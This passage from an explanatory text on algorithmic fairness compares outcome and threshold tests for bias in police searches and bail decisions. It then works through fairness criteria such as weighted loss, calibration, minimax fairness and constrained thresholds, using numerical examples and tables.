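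Economists have tried to make the test valid by adding assumptions about behaviour. Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that drivers respond to the chance of a search until everyone of a given race is equally likely to carry contraband. If so, the average driver is also the marginal one, and the hit rate equals the threshold. Critics replied that this requires drivers to know precisely how likely officers are to search them. Anwar and Fang (2006) instead checked whether the ranking of search and hit rates by drivers' race depended on the officers' race. Their method can't detect a bias that officers of all races share.

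### Estimating the threshold from police searches

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the risk distributions and thresholds together. In their model, an officer who stops a driver estimates the probability p that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if p is above a threshold that depends on the driver's race and the police department. A search finds contraband with probability p.

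Many different sets of distributions and thresholds could produce the same data. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 400 combinations of department and race. Each combination has three unknowns, a threshold and two numbers that describe the distribution of risk, but only two observations, a search rate and a hit rate. In total, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that each distribution combines an effect of race with an effect of the department, which reduces the number of unknowns to 606. They also assume that the distributions belong to the beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1.

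They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. The last column of the table converts each threshold t into an exchange rate, (1 − t)/t. This is the number of fruitless searches that officers would accept to avoid missing one driver with contraband, if they chose the threshold to balance the two errors.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) | Fruitless searches per missed driver |
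|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) | 5.7 |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) | 13.3 |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) | 15.7 |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) | 6.7 |

The hit rates for white and black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice the one for black drivers. The implied weight, which is the error weight that would make the estimated threshold optimal, is thus 0.15 for white drivers and 0.07 for black drivers.

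In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Officers searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and found contraband in 16% of those searches. For white drivers, the figures were 2% and 13%. The higher hit rate for black drivers suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. Under its model, the hit rate for black drivers is high because a larger group of them had obvious signs of contraband. In support, Simoiu and colleagues note that stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and that such searches succeed 52% of the time. They admit that it is hard to be certain which test is right.

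The gap between white and black drivers persisted when the researchers analysed years, times of day, ages and sexes separately. It also persisted when they counted only searches based on probable cause, leaving out those that might reflect a driver's probation status. With that restriction, the thresholds were 40% for white drivers and 8% for black drivers. As a further check, they replaced race with the day of the week and found that thresholds differed little between days, as one would hope.

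Some innocent explanations remain. Officers may use a lower threshold in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes them less time, or when they suspect cocaine rather than marijuana. If black drivers were more often in these situations, the average threshold would be lower for them even if officers ignored race. The data didn't record the suspected offence. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also objects on practical grounds that the test requires enough statistical knowledge to discourage many practitioners from using it.

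### Defendants at the margin of release

Bail decisions allow a more direct approach, because courts often assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, 12 of whom commit a new offence, and a lenient judge releases 70, 15 of whom do. The ten additional releases led to three additional offences, so defendants at the margin between the two judges have a 30% risk. Repeating the calculation for each race shows how much risk judges accept before detaining someone.

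Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this idea in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* to study judges in Miami and Philadelphia. If judges applied the same threshold to everyone, marginal white and black defendants would misbehave equally often. In their 2017 working paper, they estimated that release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and 4.9 points for marginal black defendants. Judges appeared to accept much more risk from white defendants. A simple comparison of average outcomes suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants, so infra-marginality could have reversed the conclusion here too.

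The calculation assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. This assumption fails when judges disagree about which defendants are dangerous. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found signs of such disagreement in New York City, where judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates among the people they released.

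Arnold, Dobbie and Hull ask two separate questions about New York. The first is whether judges release white and black defendants at different rates when their potential for misconduct is the same. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. With detention as the flag and μ as the overall base rate of misconduct, their measure of disparate impact is

(1 − μ) × (black FPR − white FPR) + μ × (white FNR − black FNR)

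This measure averages the gaps in error rates, so it can be large even when both groups face the same threshold. For groups A and B with a threshold of 0.5, it is 33 percentage points, out of a total gap of 40 points in the share of people flagged. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull chose the measure to match a legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory without any difference in intent or rules.

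To calculate disparate impact, "Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" estimates the base rate of misconduct in each group, including detained defendants whose behaviour nobody could observe. It extends the trend among the most lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The estimated misconduct risk is about 35% for white defendants and 44% for black defendants. After adjusting for court and time, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants, and disparate impact accounted for 4.2 of those points. The estimate depends on the extrapolation, but the risk for black defendants would have to be almost 52% for the disparate impact to disappear.

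They also asked whether judges used different thresholds for white and black defendants. This required a model in which each judge sees an imperfect signal of a defendant's risk and judges vary in skill. They estimated the risk of marginal defendants at 65.1% if white and 57.6% if black. Judges thus acted as if one needless detention were as bad as 1.9 missed cases of misconduct when the defendant was white, and 1.4 when the defendant was black. The 7.4 percentage point gap in risk has a standard error of 3.8, so the evidence for unequal thresholds is weaker than the evidence for disparate impact.

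Even a precise estimate of the threshold might not reveal the weight. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show that the same decisions are consistent with judges assigning different costs to errors about each race and with judges misjudging the risks. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang favour the second explanation in Miami and Philadelphia. Bias there was greater among inexperienced and part-time judges, who are more likely to rely on stereotypes, and it was similar among black and white judges, although that comparison was very imprecise. A judge in New York could use a weight of 0.65 for everyone and still detain black defendants with a true risk of 58%, by believing their risk to be 65%. That judge would need better information about risk, because the weight would already be the same for every defendant.

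## Fairness criteria that contain the error weight

Even if a court judges every defendant's risk correctly and uses one weight for everyone, errors can do more harm in one group than in another. Some fairness criteria compare that harm directly by adding up each group's false positives, weighted by c, and false negatives, weighted by 1 − c. Whether a classifier passes can therefore depend on c.

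### Equal weighted loss per person

The simplest of these criteria is equal accuracy, which *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) lists as "overall accuracy equality". It requires the same number of errors per person in every group, which is the same as requiring equal weighted loss per person with c = 1/2. Allowing other values of c gives a more general criterion, under which this quantity must be the same in every group:

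[c × (false positives) + (1 − c) × (false negatives)] / (number of people in the group)

*OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can enforce this criterion when training a classifier. The user enters a cost for each kind of error and the largest difference allowed between groups, and the system looks for the most accurate classifier within that limit. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so if the user enters unequal costs, the constraint weights errors differently from the objective.

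The next table shows the losses per 1,000 people in groups A and B, using the best common threshold for each weight.

| Error weight c | False positives and false negatives, A | Weighted loss, A | False positives and false negatives, B | Weighted loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 320 and 20 | 110 | 280 and 80 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 200 and 100 | 150 | 100 and 200 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 80 and 280 | 140 | 20 and 320 | 110 |

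The classifier meets the criterion at c = 0.5, where both groups have an accuracy of 70%. Group B is worse off at c = 0.3, and group A is worse off at c = 0.7.

The classifier treats both groups the same at each of these weights. With c = 0.3, a person's expected loss is 0.14, 0.18, 0.12 or 0.06 for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, whichever group they belong to. Group B has the higher loss because 700 of its members have one of the two lowest scores, compared with 300 in A. Unequal weighted loss, like unequal error rates, can therefore come entirely from differences in how risk is distributed within each group.

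ProPublica's counts for COMPAS show a similar reversal. Per 1,000 people, the tool made 218 false positives and 144 false negatives among black defendants, compared with 142 false positives and 188 false negatives among white defendants. The weighted losses are equal at c = 0.37. White defendants have the higher loss only if a false negative is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false positive.

If one group has more false positives per person and the other has more false negatives per person, exactly one weight makes their losses equal. An institution that chose c after seeing the errors could therefore make its classifier pass. If one group has more errors of both kinds per person, no weight makes the losses equal.

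The criterion also leaves out the costs of correct decisions, which can distort a comparison between groups with different base rates. Suppose c = 0.5, each correct flag costs 0.1, and each false negative costs 0.6. Missing a positive still costs 0.5 more than flagging one, so the best threshold doesn't change. But the total cost is now 210 in A and 190 in B, because A has more positives.

### Calibration with one equal-cost condition

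Pleiss and colleagues asked how much equality is possible if scores must stay calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that calibrated scores can't generally give both groups the same average for negatives and the same average for positives. Pleiss and colleagues replaced these two conditions with one condition on a weighted sum:

cost = a × (average score of negatives) + b × (1 − average score of positives)

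If every score is 0 or 1, the two averages in this formula are the ordinary false positive and false negative rates. The weights a and b can't be negative but may depend on the group's base rate.

The argument builds on the straight line that describes all calibrated scores for a group:

1. At one end of the line is perfect prediction, with a cost of 0. At the other end, everyone receives the group's base rate as their score, which is calibrated but says nothing about individuals. The cost rises steadily in between, so each cost corresponds to exactly one point on the line.
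2. Suppose group 1 has the higher cost and nobody can improve its scores. The designer must then raise the cost for group 2.
3. To do this, the designer picks a random share α of group 2 and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The share needed is α = (cost of group 1 − cost of group 2) / (cost of group 2 if everyone gets the base rate − cost of group 2).
4. The scores remain calibrated, because a random sample of a group has the same base rate as the whole group.

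The method fails if group 1's cost is higher than group 2's would be with no individual information. A second equal-cost condition with different weights would generally require a different point on the line. Pleiss and colleagues prove that calibrated scores can meet two such conditions, and therefore equalized odds, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

In the example population, let a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 in both groups. The cost is 0.433 in A and 0.40 in B, and it would be 0.48 in B if everyone there had a score of 0.4. To equalize the costs, the designer would have to withhold the scores of 42% of the people in B (0.033/0.08) and give them 0.4 instead. A court with a threshold of 0.5 would then release 125 of the 300 people in B it would otherwise have detained, 83 of them positives. The false positive rate would fall from 16.7% to 9.7% in B but stay at 50% in A, so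 equalizing the costs can widen the gap between the groups' false positive rates.

The error weight c enters through a and b, but it can cancel out. To weight errors by count, a designer would set a = c(1 − p) and b = (1 − c)p, where p is the group's base rate. For calibrated scores, (1 − p) times the first average equals p times the second, so the cost is the same for every c. This cost is 0.2 in both A and B, so the two groups meet this version of the condition for every c, although their decisions have equal weighted loss only at c = 0.5.

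Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets, with error rates calculated from the scores:

| Prediction | Groups | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | Equal false negative rates | Possible, but the gap in false positive rates grew |
| Heart condition | Middle-aged and older adults | Equal cost, with a false negative counting three times as much as a false positive | Very little change needed |
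| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | Equal false positive rates | Impossible with calibrated scores |

In the heart data, the two groups had almost equal costs from the start but still experienced different kinds of errors. For COMPAS, equality would have required scores for white defendants worse than giving them all the base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group without helping the other, and because a coin toss decides whose information the court ignores. Another method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but it could not reduce the number of errors. They suggest choosing between calibration and equal error rates, or collecting better data about the group with the higher cost.

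Their result applies to scores, so it doesn't settle what happens after someone sets a threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* proves that thresholding a calibrated score at c can produce a given classifier if, in every group, the share of positives is at least c among flagged people and less than c among unflagged people. Some classifiers with equal error rates across groups meet this condition. The range of possible error rates shrinks as c approaches 0 or 1.

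### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Under minimax group fairness, the designer minimizes the largest group loss but doesn't have to equalize losses across groups. Martinez and colleagues proposed this criterion for classification in 2020, and Diana, Gill and colleagues developed algorithms with guarantees in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021).

They point out that a minimax classifier is at least as good for every group as any classifier that equalises losses. If some group did worse under the minimax classifier, the equal-loss classifier would have a smaller maximum loss, which contradicts the definition of minimax. With c = 0.3, no rule can reduce B's loss below 140. The common threshold gives a loss of 140 in B and 110 in A, so it is a minimax solution. Equalising the losses would require raising A's loss to at least 140, with no benefit to B.

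*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for any non-negative loss. If two groups have equal average losses, the overall loss is at least the lowest loss achievable in the group that is harder to classify. In the example, that minimum is 140 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 125 under the common threshold. The paper concludes that any rule is "either bad or unfair" when outcomes are uncertain. This goes too far if "bad" means worse than necessary, because at c = 0.5 the most accurate rule already gives A and B equal losses.

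When no single model is best for every group, Diana and colleagues' algorithm trains a series of models. Each one minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and after each round the algorithm increases the weight on groups with high losses. The final classifier chooses at random among all the models. The proof that this approaches the minimax solution assumes that each round finds the best possible model, which ordinary training can't guarantee for classification. A second algorithm minimises the overall loss subject to a cap on every group's loss. This is useful because raising the cap slightly can sometimes reduce the overall loss considerably.

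The error weight is part of the definition of loss, so it affects which group gets priority. The worst-off group is B at c = 0.3 and A at c = 0.7. The loss needs to combine both types of error, because a designer who considered only false positive rates could reduce the highest group's rate to zero by flagging nobody.

A group can also have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict. Minimax regret, which Agarwal and Zhang proposed in 2022, compares each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) also accounts for a baseline and measures improvement proportionally. For A and B, the common threshold already gives each group its lowest achievable loss, so regret is zero at every c.

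The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports that focusing on performance for the worst-off group doesn't guarantee better results on measures that compare groups, although some studies have found improvements in equalized odds.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the possible tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy without recommending one. They represent each classifier by its average loss in each of two groups. A classifier is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other classifier does at least as well on all three measures (the two losses and the gap between them) and better on at least one. The loss can be any function of the decision and the outcome, so a designer can use the weighted loss with any c.

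The shape of the frontier depends on the classifier's inputs. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower loss than the other under the classifier that is best for it. The frontier then contains only trade-offs in which one group gains and the other loses. Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower loss under both of these classifiers. This could happen if medical records were more accurate for rich patients than for poor ones. The frontier can then include classifiers that are worse for both groups but have a smaller gap between the groups' losses.

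In one of their examples, a test is always right for one group and right 60% of the time for the other. The error rates are 0% and 40% with the test, and 50% for both groups without it, because the classifier can then only guess. A designer who cares only about the gap between the groups' error rates would ban the test.

Groups A and B are a special case because a score means the same thing in both, so the same rule is best for both. The next table shows what equal losses would require.

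| Error weight c | Lowest losses, A and B | Equal losses with one rule for everyone | Equal losses with separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 and 140 | 150 each, by not flagging a fifth of the people who score 0.8 | 140 each |
| 0.5 | 150 and 150 | 150 each, with no change | 150 each |
| 0.7 | 140 and 110 | 150 each, by flagging a fifth of the people who score 0.2 | 140 each |

With c = 0.3, the way to close the gap that adds the least total loss without using group membership is to leave some of the riskiest people unflagged. These people are mostly in A, so A's loss rises by 40 and B's by only 10. With c = 0.7, the designer would instead flag some of the least risky people, who are mostly in B. The error weight thus determines whether the frontier includes adding loss to close the gap, and who would bear the added loss.

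If the designer can use a separate rule for each group, only the better-off group's loss has to rise to reach equality. Liang and colleagues prove that the worse-off group then keeps its lowest possible loss everywhere on the frontier. A ban on using group membership would therefore increase the loss required for equality in this example.

They also show that weighting three quantities, the two group losses and the gap between them, is enough to trace the whole frontier. At c = 0.3, moving from group losses of 110 and 140 to 150 each adds 50 to their sum and removes a gap of 30. A designer who weights the two losses equally would make this change only if a point of gap mattered more than 1.67 points of loss. A minimax designer would not make it, because the larger loss would rise from 140 to 150.

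The theorem in *Algorithm Design* (2026) shows only that some preferences would support making both groups worse off to increase fairness, although the published abstract states that this choice "is justified if and only if inputs are group skewed". Liang and colleagues say they take no position on whether those preferences are right. They cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payments that left everyone worse off. Those subjects were dividing money between individuals, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people want from a classifier.

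### Weighting errors by their effect on the person

The same error can also harm some members of a group more than others. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) considers creditworthy people whom a lender refuses. These refusals are false positives when default is the positive outcome, though Ramnarayan labels the outcomes the other way round. A loan usually does more for someone earning $25,000 a year, who might use it to buy a car and reach a better job, than for someone earning $120,000. Equal rates of wrongful refusal would therefore do more harm in a poorer group.

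Equalised financial impact requires the following sum to be the same in every group:

sum over incomes of (share of the group's creditworthy applicants who have that income and are refused) × (value of a loan at that income)

If loans were equally valuable to everyone, this would be the same as requiring equal false positive rates. In one common model, the value of extra money is proportional to 1/income, so a loan is worth 4.8 times as much to someone earning $25,000 as to someone earning $120,000. If everyone in one group earned $25,000 and everyone in the other earned $120,000, a wrongful refusal rate of 5% in the first group would have the same impact as a rate of 24% in the second.

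The lender could reach those rates by approving more poor applicants or by refusing more rich ones, and the criterion doesn't distinguish between the two. Putting the harm into the loss avoids this problem. Suppose a default has a weight of 1, wrongly refusing the richer applicant has a weight of 0.2, and wrongly refusing the poorer one has a weight of 0.96. The best thresholds for the probability of default are then 0.2/1.2, or 17%, for the richer applicant and 0.96/1.96, or 49%, for the poorer one. The lender would accept more risk to help poor applicants, without refusing anyone just to equalize the rates.

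Those thresholds assume that every default does the same harm. Ramnarayan notes that a loan may trap a poor person in debt if they can't repay it, but leaves open how to weight that harm. The method also needs an estimate of the harm to each kind of person, and the data required grows roughly exponentially with the number of relevant characteristics.

### Whether one kind of error can offset another

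A weighted sum allows a group to have more errors of one kind if it has fewer of the other. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, adapt Long's marking example in a way that shows how badly this can go:

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserved the top grade but didn't get it | 100 of 102 | 1 of 201 |
| Papers that got the top grade without deserving it | 1 of 201 | 100 of 102 |
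| All errors | 101 of 303 | 101 of 303 |

Accuracy is equal for the two groups, but almost all the errors hurt the Buddhist students and help the Muslim students. Under the equal-accuracy criterion, an undeserved top grade counts as a loss to the student who receives it.

Courts face the same difficulty. A false positive harms the defendant, while a false negative benefits the defendant and harms a victim. At c = 0.5, groups A and B both have a loss of 150, but the court wrongly detains 200 people in A and 100 in B. The 200 missed offenders in B offset this difference only if their victims also belong to B, and even then the people wrongly detained in A get no benefit.

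Requiring each error rate to be equal across groups would prevent this kind of offsetting. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021) makes this point but suggests that the requirement may be too strict when the two errors do similar harm to society. The marking example is a good reason to doubt that similar harm is enough to justify relaxing the requirement, because it also matters who is harmed.

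Separate error rates, however, don't measure how much harm an error does. A gap of five percentage points in false positive rates counts the same whether a flag leads to a phone call or a month in jail. In medicine, both errors can harm the same patient, through unnecessary treatment or a missed disease. Patients might reasonably accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases, but comparing the rates separately would count the extra false alarms as a disadvantage. The case for a weighted sum is therefore much stronger in medicine than in criminal justice.

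Loi and colleagues propose that people with an equal claim to a benefit should have equal prospects of receiving it, whatever their group. This principle fits both cases. If only a paper's quality justifies a better grade, equally good papers should have equal chances of getting one, which requires equal error rates. Other views about what justifies a benefit lead to other criteria, and sometimes to none of the standard ones. Loi and colleagues also reply to Long and Hedden that course sections and rooms are not socially important groups, so those examples don't settle whether unequal error rates between religions or races are unfair.

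Some methods keep the two errors separate without requiring exactly equal error rates across groups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) looks for two worst-off groups during training, the one whose sick patients get the lowest average scores and the one whose healthy patients get the highest. It penalises the model for errors in each.

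*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) uses costs to decide how large a gap is acceptable. A group's negatives may have a higher false positive rate than negatives overall, but only by up to λ times the difference in average risk, where

λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) / (cost of the disparity)

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 50% of the negatives in A, whose average risk is 0.5, and 30% of all negatives, whose average risk is 0.4. The 20-point gap is acceptable only if λ is at least 2. A designer who uses this criterion must therefore assign a weight to disparity as well as to each kind of error.

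## Group fairness constraints as group-specific weights

A designer can set a limit on disparity instead of giving it a weight, then look for the classifier with the lowest weighted loss within that limit. The result is usually a separate threshold for each group. Since the best threshold equals the error weight, this is equivalent to giving each group its own error weight.

### The threshold theorem

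In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved this for pretrial detention. They value a decision rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus c times the number of people it detains. Detaining someone who would have committed a violent crime is therefore worth 1 − c, and detaining someone who wouldn't have is worth −c. Maximising this value is the same as minimising the weighted loss with error weight c.

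The best rule depends on the constraint:

- With no constraint, detain everyone whose risk is at least c.
- If detention rates must be equal, detain everyone whose risk is at least a threshold that depends on their group.
- If false positive rates must be equal, the rule has the same form, but the thresholds are different.
- If detention rates must be equal only among people who share certain legitimate risk factors, such as the number of prior convictions, the threshold depends on those factors as well as the group.

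If the court must detain the same share of each group, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, whatever that share is.

For equal false positive rates, the proof shows how to improve any rule that detains some people while releasing riskier members of the same group. Suppose a court detains ten people in group B who score 0.4 and releases fifteen who score 0.6. If it instead releases the ten and detains the fifteen, it frees six negatives and detains six others, so the false positive rate stays the same, but it detains nine positives instead of four. Such swaps are possible until the rule is a threshold. The argument also works when the false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount.

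The theorem assumes that no large set of people has exactly the same risk score. Groups A and B have only four scores, so the best rule may have to randomly flag only some of the people at one score. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) covers a much wider class of constraints, including limits on how often a classifier may abstain. It shows that an optimal rule needs randomness only between options that are tied once the constraint's penalty is included.

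### Equal false positive rates in the example population

With c = 0.55 or c = 0.45, the best unconstrained rule flags everyone in groups A and B who scores 0.6 or more. It has a weighted loss of 300 and false positive rates of 50% in A and 16.7% in B.

Now suppose the two rates must be equal. Raising the common rate by one percentage point adds four false positives in A and six in B. It also flags some more positives, and their number depends on the scores of the next people in line:

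| Common false positive rate | Next score to flag, A | Next score to flag, B | Positives gained per false positive added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 3.3% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3.3% to 16.7% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 16.7% to 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 20% to 46.7% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 46.7% to 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 80% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Raising the rate lowers the loss as long as the value in the last column is above the cost ratio. With c = 0.55, the cost ratio is 1.22 and the best common rate is 20%. With c = 0.45, the ratio is 0.82 and the best common rate rises to 46.7%.

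| | c = 0.55 | c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in A | Everyone who scores 0.8 | Everyone who scores 0.8 and eight ninths of those who score 0.6 |
| Flagged in B | Everyone who scores 0.6 or more and one ninth of those who score 0.4 | Everyone who scores 0.4 or more |
| Total flagged | 733 | 1,267 |
| False positives | 200 | 467 |
| False negatives | 467 | 200 |
| Weighted loss | 320 | 320 |

Under the constraint, the choice between these two weights changes the decision for more than 500 people, although it would otherwise affect no one. At c = 0.5, every common rate between 20% and 46.7% gives the same loss, 333.

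Both constrained rules also have equal false negative rates across the two groups, 46.7% at c = 0.55 and 20% at c = 0.45, so they satisfy equalized odds. This is a coincidence of the example, in which the two groups' ROC curves overlap for false positive rates between 20% and 46.7%.

A Lagrange multiplier gives the weights implied by the constrained rule. It is a number, λ, that puts a price on the difference between the two rates. The designer adds this price to the loss and then minimises the total without a constraint. Writing FP and FN for the numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group, the total is

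c × (FP in A + FP in B) + (1 − c) × (FN in A + FN in B) + λ × (FP in A / 400 − FP in B / 600)

Collecting the terms for each group gives a false positive a weight of c + λ/400 in group A and c − λ/600 in group B. A false negative still has a weight of 1 − c in both groups.

With c = 0.55, the rule flags only some of the people in B who score 0.4. That can be optimal only if flagging them and not flagging them are equally good, so B's cost ratio must equal their odds of being positive, 0.4/0.6:

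(0.55 − λ/600) / 0.45 = 2/3

This gives λ = 150, so the cost ratio in A is (0.55 + 150/400) / 0.45, or about 2.06. The court originally considered one false positive as bad as 1.22 false negatives. Under the constraint, it acts as if the ratio were 2.06 in A and 0.67 in B, which gives thresholds of 0.67 and 0.40. If c were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the same λ would imply cost ratios of 1.5 in A and 0.36 in B.

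The original cost ratio is the average of the two implied ratios, weighted by the number of negatives in each group: 0.4 × 2.06 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1.22. Such a constraint therefore can't raise the weight on false positives in one group without lowering it in the other.

The implied weights describe the constrained rule. An observer could not recover them from the flags alone, because in group A any cost ratio between 1.5 and 4 leads to the same decisions as 2.06. If the court had required equal false negative rates instead, it would have flagged the same people at c = 0.55, but the multiplier would have changed the weights on false negatives. Group A's implied cost ratio would then have been 2.75.

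### Formulas for approximate constraints

Exact equality is often stricter than a designer needs. Menon and Williamson derive the best rules for approximate constraints by treating unfairness as a problem of predicting group membership from the classifier's decisions. If a classifier flags 70% of A and 30% of B, someone who sees only the flags can guess a person's group fairly well. Guessing A for flagged people and B for unflagged people gives a balanced error (the average of the two groups' error rates) of 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points equals 100% minus twice that error, so limiting the gap is equivalent to setting a minimum for the error.

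A limit on the ratio of the two rates works similarly, but with unequal weights. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. For two groups, this rule sets a lower limit on a weighted error, with weights of 5/9 and 4/9 on the two kinds of wrong guess.

The designer then minimises the weighted loss minus λ times the error of guessing the group. Write p for a person's risk and π for the overall base rate. Let s be A's share of the population and a the probability that this person belongs to A, given the information that the classifier uses. Let s₊ and a₊ be the same two quantities among positives only. For limits on the difference between two rates, the best rules are:

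| Limited difference | Group membership is an input | Group membership is not an input |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rates | In A, flag if p > c + λ(1 − s). In B, flag if p > c − λs | Flag if p > c + λ(a − s) |
| False negative rates | In A, flag if p × [1 − λ(1 − s₊)/π] > c. In B, flag if p × [1 + λs₊/π] > c | Flag if p × [1 − λ(a₊ − s₊)/π] > c |

In the top row, the constraint adds an amount to the threshold, because every flag affects the positive prediction rate. In the bottom row, it multiplies the risk, because only positives affect the false negative rate. Song and colleagues treat these four rules as the standard that a training method should reproduce.

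If the classifier can use group membership, each group has one threshold. With c = 0.55, equal positive prediction rates in the example require λ = 0.3, which gives thresholds of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B. The court flags 400 people in each group, including a third of those in B who score 0.4, and the loss is 330.

If the classifier can't use group membership, the threshold varies from person to person and is higher for people whose characteristics resemble those of group A. A court can therefore follow a ban on using race and still apply a stricter or more lenient standard to people with characteristics that are more common in one race.

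The ban can also greatly increase the loss. In the pooled population, the probability of belonging to A equals the score, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 belong to A. If the score is the only input, with c = 0.55 and λ = 1, each person's threshold is 0.05 above their score, so the rule flags nobody and has a loss of 450. No other rule based only on the score has a lower loss while flagging equal shares of the two groups.

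If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule based only on the score flags everyone who scores 0.8 and half of those who score 0.2, but nobody in between. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 30%, and the loss is 412.5, compared with 320 when the court can use group membership. The example is extreme because the score carries all the information about the group. A classifier with more inputs could usually find people whose risk is high but whose group is hard to guess.

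To apply Menon and Williamson's formulas, the designer can estimate p and a with two separate models, such as logistic regressions, and combine the estimates using the chosen λ. Changing λ doesn't require retraining either model. Menon and Williamson tested this method on the German loan data, with applicants older than 25 as one of the groups. It was generally competitive with an existing method that builds the constraint into training, and had a lower balanced error at the strictest fairness levels.

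### How the weight changes the price of a constraint

Menon and Williamson define a fairness frontier, which gives the lowest additional loss for each required level of fairness. The additional loss is zero for requirements that the best unconstrained classifier already meets. Beyond that range, the frontier is convex when the requirement limits a difference between groups, so each equal step towards equality adds at least as much loss as the one before. The range with no additional loss is larger when the characteristics that predict the outcome are weak predictors of group membership.

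In the example with c = 0.55, a limit of 33.3 points or more on the gap between false positive rates does not increase the loss. As the limit tightens from 33.3 to 3.3 points, the court stops flagging people in A who score 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.5 units per point. Below 3.3 points, the court has to start flagging people in B who score 0.4, and the loss rises by 1.5 units per point. Exact equality adds 20 units of loss in total, a quarter of it from the last 3.3 points.

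The range of gap limits that leave the weighted loss unchanged depends on the weight. At c = 0.7, the unconstrained gap is 16.7 points, so a limit of 20 points would not increase the loss. At c = 0.55, the same limit would increase it by 6.7.

The price of exact equality also varies with c:

| Error weight c | Best common false positive rate | Loss without the constraint | Loss with the constraint | Price |
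|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 250 | 272.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 300 | 305 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20% to 46.7% | 300 | 333.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 300 | 306.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 16.7% | 250 | 276.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The price of fairness is low at c = 0.4 and c = 0.6 because many people have scores exactly at the threshold, and the court can flag them or not without changing the loss. At c = 0.5 nobody's score is close to the threshold, so any change in who is flagged raises the loss. A study that reports the price of fairness at one weight therefore gives little information about the price at another.

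At the two ends of the table, the fairness constraint does not increase the loss because the best rule flags everyone or nobody. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* points out that such trivial classifiers always satisfy equalized odds, as does a rule that flags people at random at the same rate in every group. A designer can therefore always meet the requirement, but sometimes only by using a rule with no predictive value.

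In the example, the best rule under equalized odds flags nobody once c is above 0.73, while the unconstrained rule keeps flagging people who score 0.8 until c reaches 0.8. At c = 0.75, the unconstrained loss is 225 and the loss under equalized odds is 250, the same loss the court would get without a score. The best rule under equalized odds flags everyone when c is below 0.27, while the unconstrained rule does so only when c is below 0.2.

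How much a fairness constraint increases the loss also depends on whether the designer has the scores or only the decisions of an existing classifier. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" shows how to adjust the decisions without the scores. For each group, the designer chooses the probability of flagging someone whom the classifier flagged and the probability of flagging someone whom it didn't. With two groups, there are four probabilities, and a linear program can find the values that minimise any weighted loss subject to equalized odds.

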